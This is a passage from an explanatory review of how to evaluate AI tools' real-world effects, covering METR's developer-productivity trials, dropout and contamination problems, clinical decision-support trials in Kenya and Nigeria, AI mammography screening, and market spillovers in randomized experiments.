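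A gain can also stay steady while the part due to novelty fades. Suppose novelty adds 3 tasks a week in the first month and none by the fourth, while skill with the tool adds 1 in the first month and 4 by the fourth. The gain is 4 tasks a week in both months, but 3 of the first month's 4 came from novelty. The effect of being observed may not fade if managers keep watching.

Some Microsoft engineers may have tried the command-line version of Copilot out of curiosity. Engineers who already used Copilot in their code editors had 49 to 83% higher odds of trying it than engineers who didn't, but 12 to 15% lower odds of using it regularly in the first two weeks after trying it. The existing Copilot users may have liked trying new tools, or they may have been satisfied with what they had. At Alibaba, use of the assistant rose over the four weeks of the trial, whereas it would be expected to fall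 if agents were only curious about it.

### Controls for each mechanism

The simplest protection against an observation effect is to give both groups equal contact with the researchers. If agents with the assistant get two hours of training and a weekly call from the researchers, the others should get the same calls and two hours of training on something else. The startup trial did something similar by giving its control group workshops on general business practice. Researchers can estimate the size of the effect by comparing the control group with a third group they never contact. In the call-centre example, the uncontacted agents would solve 10 cases a day, while the contacted agents without the assistant would solve 11.

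Outcomes that the firm already logs for everyone, such as repeat contacts, don't remind anyone of the study and are less prone to demand effects than questionnaire answers. It also helps if managers describe the pilot neutrally, as a comparison of two ways to support agents, and if someone outside the firm collects any survey answers.

To control for expectation, researchers can give the comparison group a new tool without AI, such as a better search function for standard replies, and introduce it with the same enthusiasm. The trial then measures how much more the assistant helps than that tool does. If the search function adds half a case a day and the assistant adds one, the trial will show a gain of half a case. That is the right figure for a firm choosing between the two, but too low for a firm that would otherwise buy nothing.

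Giving both groups a new tool also helps account for the effect of novelty, but only long follow-up with a hold-out group can show whether the gain lasts. Agents without the assistant are less likely to feel slighted if they don't see colleagues using it. At Alibaba, 84% of customer-service agents worked from home, which reduced this risk somewhat. Promising the tool later to agents who don't have it may keep up their morale, though they might then put off difficult work until it arrives.

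True blinding would deal with several of these problems at once, but the person using a tool can nearly always tell what it does. Kosch and colleagues found 27 relevant publications on placebo effects in research on how people use computers, but only four compared a working system with a sham one. In a workplace, a sham assistant would have to produce plausible but unhelpful suggestions. Agents would soon notice that the suggestions didn't help, and if they didn't notice, customers might suffer. The therapy trial could attempt deception because its patients received written feedback either way and had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them.

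Blinding is easier when people never see the tool. Alibaba's assistant showed its suggestions only to the agents, so customers saw no AI label, and the rise in ratings is unlikely to reflect their expectations of AI.

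## What happens to a trial when people refuse to work without AI?

To measure an AI tool's effect by experiment, researchers need some people to work without it. By late 2025, many software developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR ran into this problem when it tried to repeat its first trial, which had found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, with newer tools.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original 16 developers came back, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of open-source projects. Each developer again listed tasks in advance and was randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. The data cover more than 800 tasks. METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

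When AI was allowed, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time per task (confidence interval −38% to +9%), and new developers took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is not clear evidence that the tools improved, because the first figure describes all 16 developers and the second only the ten who agreed to return.

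### Missing developers and missing tasks

A growing share of developers told METR they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even when paid to work on tasks of their own choosing. If the developers who refuse to take part are the ones who gain most from AI, the average gain measured in the trial will be lower than the average for all developers.

Among developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had also held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The share of tasks they withheld is unknown. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. If such a task were randomly assigned to be done without AI, the developer would earn $900 for the 18 extra hours at $50 an hour, compared with $2,700 at the old rate. The pay cut therefore probably made the problem worse, although METR thinks that developers'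 higher expectations of AI mattered more.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. AI saves a little time on seven of them and a lot on the other three.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary tasks | 70 | 63 | 10% |
| Three tasks that suit AI best | 60 | 24 | 60% |
| All ten | 130 | 87 | 33% |

If the developer never submits the last three tasks, even a perfect trial will find a saving of 10% instead of 33%. The lottery still gives the right estimate for tasks that people are willing to do by hand, but that estimate is too low for the developer's work as a whole.

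The example assumes that developers know which tasks AI will speed up. They were badly wrong about the average effect in METR's first trial, but they may still be able to rank their tasks by how much AI would help. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the public data and found a time saving of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This is only weak support, because TFD gives no margins of error and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference.

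### Unfinished tasks and overlapping work

Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. Dropping tasks after assignment harms a trial differently from withholding them beforehand, because the finished tasks in the two groups are no longer comparable.

Suppose the developer in the example submits all ten tasks but gives up on the three long ones whenever AI is forbidden. With many such developers, the finished tasks average 8.7 hours with AI and 10 hours without it, an apparent saving of 13%, which understates the true saving. If people instead mostly drop small jobs that aren't worth doing by hand, the remaining tasks in the no-AI group are longer than average and AI looks better than it is.

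Coding agents also make it hard to say how long a task took. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer writes instructions for 10 minutes, waits for 50 and checks the result for 20. If the developer records all 80 minutes, the task took a third longer with the agent. But if the developer spent the wait on another task, the job took only 30 minutes of work, half as much as by hand. Participants told METR that they found such time difficult to report. Counting the wait makes AI look worse, and forgetting the time lost in switching between tasks makes it look better.

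The finished work wasn't always equivalent either. Some developers said the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they could use AI. When that happens, a difference in completion time partly reflects a difference in the work produced.

METR considers these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks. It expects those omissions to make the measured speedup too small, so it calls its estimate a likely lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. That judgement is about the direction of the bias, and chance could still have made the estimate too high. METR bases its belief that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 largely on conversations with participants, and it calls the trial itself "very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

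### Putting bounds on what is missing

An analyst can put bounds on AI's effect across all tasks by assuming a range for the missing results. TFD estimates an overall time saving of 6% in METR's second trial. If developers withheld tasks that made up a fifth of their work, and AI would have saved between nothing and 60% of the time on those, the saving on all their work would lie between 0.8 × 6 = 4.8% and 4.8 + 0.2 × 60 = 16.8%. This range depends on both assumptions, and METR has no data to test either.

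TFD tried a more extreme scenario, in which half of the tasks and developers were missing and the missing half had large gains, and got a saving of 20%. METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers, so 20% is better read as a deliberately high scenario than as a corrected estimate.

When people drop out after the lottery, a method the economist David Lee published in 2009 requires less guesswork. Suppose each group starts with five tasks. The AI group finishes all five, in 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 hours, and the no-AI group finishes four, in an average of 7 hours. Lee's method assumes that anyone who would finish a task without AI would also finish it with AI. So one of the AI group's five tasks would have been abandoned without AI, but nobody knows which. The other four average 5 hours if it was the longest task and 7 if it was the shortest. AI therefore saves an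 average of between 0 and 2 hours on tasks that people would finish either way.

The range is much narrower when the two groups finish at similar rates. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an online trial in Argentina in late 2025. Participants had to diagnose a business problem and write a reply to their boss, and a random half could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Among the 1,795 people randomized, 64% of those with the assistant finished, compared with 66% of those without it. The extra finishers make up about 3% of the control group's finishers. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, removing that 3% from the top or the bottom would shift the control group's average by about 0.07 standard deviations. Access to the assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants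 and 0.83 among more educated ones, so dropouts can't explain the result.

### Control groups that use AI anyway

People who accept a place in the control group may still use AI. The rules of the Argentine trial forbade outside help, but 31% of the control group left the page during the task. Cruces and colleagues saved each person's text every minute and looked for traces of a chatbot or for long passages that appeared all at once. They estimate that 13% of the control group used AI, while 84% of the treated group used the assistant. Their method would miss someone who read an answer off a phone and typed it in.

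When people in the control group can find AI for themselves, a trial measures the effect of the extra access it provides. Suppose an employer's AI assistant helps each user complete two more tasks a day, and 90% of the staff who get it use it. In the control group, 60% use a public chatbot that is just as good. The groups then differ by an average of 2 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.6 tasks per person per day. If everybody in both groups used AI, the difference would be zero, even though AI still added two tasks a day for each user.

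Dividing by the difference in use recovers the effect of AI here, because 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. But this gives the wrong answer if one tool helps more than the other. If the public chatbot adds only one task a day, the control group gains 0.6 tasks and the treated group gains 1.8. Dividing the difference of 1.2 by 0.3 gives 4, twice the true effect of the better tool. The error arises because the lottery both increased the number of people using AI and moved some existing users to a better product, while the calculation treats the whole gain as coming from the new users.

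*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends logging what participants actually use and comparing rule-breaking between the groups. The logs would have to record whether participants used a tool and which one.

The machine-learning conference ICML ran into the same difficulty in 2026, when it randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging the work. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, ran a sample of the reviews through an AI-text detector, which classified 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. Such detectors make mistakes, but the ban clearly didn't produce a group without AI. In an anonymous survey of the conference's reviewers, 22.5%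 of those under the ban admitted using a language model.

Scores for the same paper differed by only 0.002 points on a six-point scale between the two policies, with an interval from −0.067 to 0.071. This is good evidence that the choice of policy hardly affects scores, but much weaker evidence about the effect of AI use. If the 12.8-percentage-point difference in human-written reviews reflects the real difference in AI use, dividing the interval by 0.128 gives a range of about half a point in either direction for that effect.

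The lottery also left out the reviewers with the strongest views, because only the half of those asked who were happy with either policy could enter. Another third preferred the permissive policy, so the trial, like METR's, provides little evidence about the people keenest on AI.

### Trials that people will still join

METR has proposed several ways around refusal. One is to run shorter, more intensive trials and pay participants more. A developer who won't give up AI for months might do so for a few days, but a short trial can't show how people learn or reorganize their work. The pay required is also likely to rise as tools improve. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and a language model had estimated the salaries.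 It suggests asking again and then actually taking access away from some respondents at random.

Another option is to randomly assign each developer to work either with AI or without it for the whole trial. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks to avoid doing them without AI. But more people would refuse to join, because they would risk losing AI for every task. The estimate would also be noisier, because this design would compare two groups of fewer than 30 people who differ in skill, whereas METR's second trial could compare hundreds of tasks, many of them by the same person.

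A trial can give everyone the same task, so that participants can't choose what to submit, and some AI, which removes most of the reason to refuse. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that did both. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster, and were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The pilot counted only hours of active human work, which excluded time spent waiting for agents. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

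The 1.8 figure comes from comparing two models, so it can't be compared with the −18% and −4% from the second trial, which tested AI against no AI. It also comes from a single task with a clear numerical target. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a LessWrong post, recommends comparing successive models because people are increasingly unwilling to work without AI, but warns that such tests may exaggerate the gain. AI companies tend to train their models to do well on tasks that are easy to grade. People also change what they work on once a new model arrives, so a speed-up on last year's tasks may not apply to this year's.

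Observational studies avoid the problem of refusal because nobody has to agree to give up a tool. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used a period when developers lost access to Fable 5, along with several model upgrades, to study how much of their code was accepted into projects. It found that higher-scoring models did not increase the amount accepted, even though Fable 5 scores 80.0% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and the older Opus 4.8 scores 69.2%. This doesn't contradict METR's pilot, because code review can delay the extra work, as Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* using data from 718 firms. The evidence on three of the upgrades is thin because their comparison groups had only 17 to 27 developers.

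METR has also tried to estimate AI's effect on a whole organization without an experiment, using internal records, surveys and interviews for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Because there was no comparison group, the 80% figure depends on ruling out other causes one by one. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

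## Does better clinical work with AI make patients healthier?

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, hosted two studies between January and July 2025 that compared care with and without the same AI tool. In the first, physicians who read the clinicians' notes found fewer errors when the clinician had the tool. The second also followed patients for two weeks and found no clear difference in recovery between the groups.

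Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with about three years of training who often has no specialist to consult. The tool, AI Consult, runs OpenAI's GPT-4o model in the background of the electronic medical record. Whenever the officer finishes part of the note, such as the diagnosis, the model checks it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers have to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer got a yellow alert to check the boy's heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. The case illustrates how the tool can help a patient, but one case can't establish how often that happens.

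### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analysed 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which visits involved AI, read a sample of 5,666 records. In the main period, from March, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is one fewer treatment error per 14 visits, which implies that the panel found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI.

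Some of the 13% reduction in treatment errors may come from coaching or from clinicians being watched, rather than from the software. In February, when clinicians had the tool but only initial training, treatment errors were 4% lower and the confidence interval included zero. From March, Penda coached the AI group, praised its best users and told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues, but did none of this for the comparison group.

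The physicians on the panel also disagreed a good deal. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error was 0.22. Random disagreement makes a real improvement look smaller, while a shared preference for fuller notes would make it look larger. By April, the typical note had about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers work there.

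Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients have no recorded answer.

### The same tool in a trial of recovery

The second study began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reports a cluster-randomized trial that randomly assigned clinicians, so each patient's group depended on who treated them. It included 103 clinical officers, 52 of them with AI Consult, and 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Researchers phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed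 unplanned hospital care or had a missed diagnosis. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which patients' clinicians had AI Consult.

The panel rated the AI group's notes higher. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and for 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

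The main analysis, which adjusts for clinic and clinician, points in the opposite direction. It puts the odds of failure 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The likely reason is that the two groups attended different clinics. At one clinic, Pipeline, 90 of the analysed patients were in the AI group and 585 in the control group, while at Kawangware the numbers were 329 and 24. An invented example shows how this can reverse a result:

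| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with milder cases | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with more serious cases | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

AI prevents a fifth of the failures at each clinic here, but the overall failure rate is higher with AI because most of the AI patients attended the clinic with serious cases.

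Both ways of reporting the Kenyan result can therefore mislead. The raw percentages suggest slight harm, and the "23% decrease" that NPR mentions suggests a sizeable benefit, although NPR adds that it wasn't statistically significant. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients in absolute terms, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

### Was the trial large enough?

A trial's statistical power is its chance of producing a significant result when an effect of a given size is real. Power is low when the outcome is rare, because most patients do well in either group and provide little information about the difference. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

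n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which reflects the chosen significance level and power. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, this gives

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.000025 ≈ 10,800

The trial had fewer than half that many patients per group. It needed even more than that number because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, and Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by planning for 50% more patients. They designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, a very large effect for software that gives advice.

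We can use the first study to estimate what a realistic effect might be. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented 13% of the errors that lead to failure, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to 1.74%.

| Fall in treatment failures | Patients needed per group | With the trial's allowance for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
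| 2.0% to 1.74% | 43,000 | 64,000 |

With about 4,700 patients per group, the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%, and a much smaller chance of detecting a fall to 1.74%. The true effect could be larger than 13% if the tool is best at catching dangerous mistakes, or smaller if many failures have nothing to do with treatment. Either way, the trial is good evidence against a very large benefit but only weak evidence against a modest one.

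Deaths and hospital stays matter more to patients but are even rarer, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group. Agweyu and colleagues say detecting a modest effect on such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and co-author Bilal Mateen told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000.

### Why better notes might not mean better health

The results may mean that the benefit is small, or that it comes too late for a 14-day trial to measure. Treating high blood pressure, for example, mainly prevents strokes and heart attacks years later. Many other patients have a cold or a similar illness that goes away by itself, so a better diagnosis barely affects how they feel two weeks later. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

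The notes may also have improved partly because officers recorded more, rather than because they gave better care. For example, a prompt from AI Consult might lead an officer to write down advice that parents were already getting. In the trial, officers could copy the model's suggestions into the notes that the panel later graded. When Korom and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 grade the notes from the first study, it found 22% fewer treatment errors, while physicians found 13% fewer. They suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the larger reduction, because a language model had also been checking the notes as clinicians wrote them.

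Prescriptions are a better test of whether care changed. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, the incorrect use of malaria drugs or the treatment of newly diagnosed high blood pressure. These comparisons cover few patients, so they could have missed real changes. But spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient in the AI group (interval $0.04 to $0.25), which longer notes can't explain and which is more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model. The spending comparison was one of several that weren't planned, though, and lower spending on antibiotics doesn't necessarily make patients healthier.

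Spillovers to the control group could also have hidden a benefit. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases, and one clinician in the first study said that better notes had a "ripple effect" on colleagues without the tool. Some of the trial's control group had probably used AI Consult until a few days earlier, since the second lottery drew on largely the same workforce, and they may have kept what they learned. During the first study, the share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and hardly changed in the control group.

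Spillovers would also shrink the difference in notes, but that difference remained large. So spillovers may have weakened the estimated effect on patients, but they probably didn't erase a big one. The remaining possibility is that AI Consult doesn't help patients recover at all, which the trial can't distinguish from preventing a few failures per 1,000 patients.

### Physicians who examined the same patients

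*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether reviewers who read notes can recognize better care. The study took place in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from January to May 2025. A community health worker examined each of 660 patients, wrote a care plan, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and afterwards compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was written with AI. Because of an early software error, the ratings come only from the last 491 patients, for whom the order of the two plans was random.

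This design can catch mistakes that don't appear in the patient's record. Suppose a woman has a fever and pain when urinating, but the health worker never asks about urination. The note lists a fever and a plan to test for malaria, and a reviewer finds nothing wrong with it. The model can't detect the missing symptom either, because it is given the same note. A physician who questions the woman can learn about the pain, and a urine test can confirm the infection. The researchers therefore also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them.

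After receiving the model's feedback, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said in 95% of cases that the model helped them provide better care. The treating physicians saw little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and feedback lowered that share by 0.9 percentage points, with an interval from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but health workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless.

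The laboratory results were mixed too. After feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests, and nearly all the tests they dropped would have been negative. But they added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each was positive. About 11% of the patients assessed for anaemia had it, so testing 27 of them at random would have found about three cases. The shortfall may be due to chance because there were so few tests, but there was no sign that the model's feedback led health workers to test the right patients. The share of patients who got the wrong treatment for one of the three conditions, or missed the right one, didn't change significantly.

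For 59 patients, academic physicians who had never met them also rated the plans. The share of plans in which they found errors fell by 16 percentage points after feedback, compared with a statistically insignificant 4 points in the treating physicians' ratings of the same patients. The academic physicians could also read the treating physician's notes and the test results, so missing information can't fully explain the gap. Abaluck and colleagues think patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure account for much of it. The academic physicians gave more credit to plans that addressed the high blood pressure. They may have understood the long-term danger better, or the treating physicians may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking the pills.

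Patient outcomes can't settle that disagreement, because the physicians treated all the patients and no one carried out the health workers' plans. The researchers also chose the 59 patients for having a harmful original plan or a large change in rating, so the sample wasn't random. Still, the Nigerian results weaken the case for treating reviewers' approval as proof of better care, and the first Penda study relies mainly on such approval.

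### Cancers found, cancers missed and deaths

Breast screening has a more objective outcome than the quality of a note. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read an image and marked suspicious areas. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report this outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews all three of the trial's analyses.

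| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Deaths from breast cancer | Not an outcome | Not an outcome | |

AI clearly increased the number of cancers found. But some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to surgery or drugs that don't benefit the patient.

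The result for interval cancers is less certain. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI was no more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 18% just meets that standard. The trial therefore supports the narrower conclusion that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% without a large increase in missed cancers.

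Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

If AI had found the extra cancers but the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) = 78.4%. So most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers, and would appear even if all of them were overdiagnosed.

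AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range for that difference from a fall of 0.70 to a rise of 0.28. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced at a later screening, more than two years on, or never. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. Those features are encouraging, but a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused harm can share them. Sánchez notes that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths.

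### When can an intermediate outcome stand in for health?

Deaths often take too long to measure, so doctors use a surrogate outcome, an earlier measure that stands in for the one patients care about. A surrogate is most trustworthy when earlier trials have shown that treatments which improve it also improve health. Interval cancer rates have some support of this kind. According to *Outcome of breast cancer screening in Denmark*, low interval cancer rates in the original screening trials predicted a later fall in breast cancer deaths, as did high detection rates. But the type of cancer detected also matters. *The Edinburgh randomised trial of breast cancer screening* reports many in situ cancers, which haven't yet spread into surrounding tissue, and predicts that finding them will prevent fewer deaths than reducing the number of small cancers that have reached the lymph nodes.

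Researchers can also adjust a surrogate for extra diagnoses. *Randomised controlled trial of mammographic screening in women from age 40* (Moss, Waller and colleagues, 2005) used the characteristics of 1,287 cancers to predict deaths in a British trial of 160,921 women. The screened group had 8% more invasive cancers because of earlier diagnosis, and the predictions adjusted for this excess instead of counting it as a success.

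A surrogate can fail if the tool also affects health in some other way. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, AI assistance during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain was mostly in small adenomas, and the trial didn't measure cancers or deaths. In another study, which compared doctors before and after they routinely used AI, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If that decline is real, patients could be worse off whenever the system is unavailable, and a trial that counts only adenomas found with AI wouldn't measure that harm.

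Some plausible surrogates, such as how few patients seek care elsewhere, can even look better when treatment is worse. In the first Penda study, 7.9% of patients whom reviewers judged to have received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. People who expect an antibiotic may leave satisfied when they get one they don't need.

For a tool like AI Consult, a good surrogate would be the number of patients with a laboratory-confirmed illness who receive a treatment that earlier trials have shown to work. Suppose a drug prevents one serious complication for every 20 infected people who take it, and because of AI, 200 more infected people among 100,000 patients take it. That would prevent about ten complications, far too few to detect by counting complications in a trial of ordinary size. The estimate of ten would still be credible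 if the patients resemble those in the drug trials and if evaluators subtract the harm to any uninfected people who receive the drug because of the AI.

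## How do effects on participants become effects on welfare?

Sellers compete for the same customers and jobseekers for the same jobs, so one person's gain can come at another's expense, which rarely happens among patients in a clinical trial. A trial among competitors can correctly measure the difference between people with and without an AI tool and still give a badly wrong estimate of the tool's overall effect on everyone.

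Suppose 100 online sellers share 1,000 sales a week, 10 each, and a lottery gives 50 of them an AI tool that writes product descriptions. Weekly sales rise to 12 for each seller with the tool and fall to 8 for each seller without it. The trial shows a gap of 4 sales per seller, but total sales are still 50 × 12 + 50 × 8 = 1,000. The gap is 4 because each treated seller gained 2 sales and each control seller lost 2. If the platform then gives everyone the tool, each seller goes back to 10 sales.

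If the tool had attracted new customers instead, the 50 sellers who had it might each have risen to 12 sales while the others stayed at 10. The trial would show a gap of only 2 sales per seller, although total sales would have grown by 100. Neither figure measures whether buyers gained, for instance because better descriptions led them to products that suited them.

The sales gains in the online-retail trials are ambiguous for similar reasons. Fang and colleagues note that some of the extra purchases may have replaced ones that customers would have made later or in another category. Rival shops could also respond with new prices or advertising.

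### Randomizing markets

One solution is to randomize whole markets, so that the sellers who lose customers are in the same group as the sellers who gain them. *A Design-Based Approach to Testing and Inference in (Quasi-)Experiments with Spillovers* (2026) describes an experiment in which Muralidharan and colleagues randomized entire mandals, which are Indian subdistricts. Comparing markets where everyone has the tool with markets where nobody has it gives the total effect, but doesn't show who gained at whose expense.

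A two-stage design can show both. A first lottery decides what share of each market gets the tool, and a second picks who gets it. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (2026) credits the design to Hudgens and Halloran (2008). In the table, each market has 100 sellers and 1,000 sales, and buyers are 1.5 times as likely to choose a given seller if that seller has the tool.

| Share of sellers with AI | Sales per seller with AI | Sales per seller without AI | Average per seller |
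|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10.0 | 10 |
| 25% | 13.3 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 75% | 10.9 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 100% | 10.0 | – | 10 |

Sellers without AI make 2 fewer sales in the 50% markets than in the 0% markets, and that difference is the spillover. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, 2026) develops statistical tests for comparing untreated units at different treatment shares in this way. The total effect, shown in the last column, is zero.

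Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used the design to study job-search assistance for young, educated jobseekers in France. They randomly set the share of eligible jobseekers assigned to the programme at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% in each of 235 local labour markets. After eight months, jobseekers in the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those outside it. But the gains didn't last, and they came partly from participants taking jobs that other jobseekers would have got. Crépon and colleagues conclude that the programme had very little net benefit, which an ordinary trial would have missed.

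These designs need many separate markets, and an online platform may have only one. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) proposes testing, without a lottery, whether firms with little exposure to AI do worse when their rivals in the same industry and province are more exposed. So far the test has been run only on simulated data. In real data, a slump in AI-heavy industries would look the same as business stealing.

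### AI in the hiring market

In June and July 2023, an online labour platform ran a trial with 181,962 employers who were starting to post their first job. The platform offered a randomly chosen group the option to describe the job in a sentence or two and have the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo draft the post. About three quarters accepted, and most of them used the draft without editing it.

Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, report that offering employers AI help with writing job posts cut writing time by 44% and made employers 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of hires didn't rise. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* reports that posts written with AI were 15% less likely to lead to a hire, which roughly cancels the increase in posts (1.19 × 0.85 ≈ 1.01).

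Employers still benefited slightly, since they saved time and hired as many people as before. The harm fell on jobseekers, who weren't part of the lottery. Previously, a long, detailed post was a sign that the employer had put time into it and was serious about hiring. With AI, employers who only wanted to see who was available could produce one too. The posts also became more generic, which made it harder for jobseekers to tell whether they were suitable for the job.

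Wiles and Horton estimate that jobseekers' losses per post were six times employers' time savings. An earlier draft, *More, but Worse* (2024), counted 106,565 additional applications to the treated group's posts. Some of these probably replaced applications to other jobs, so the count may overstate the wasted effort.

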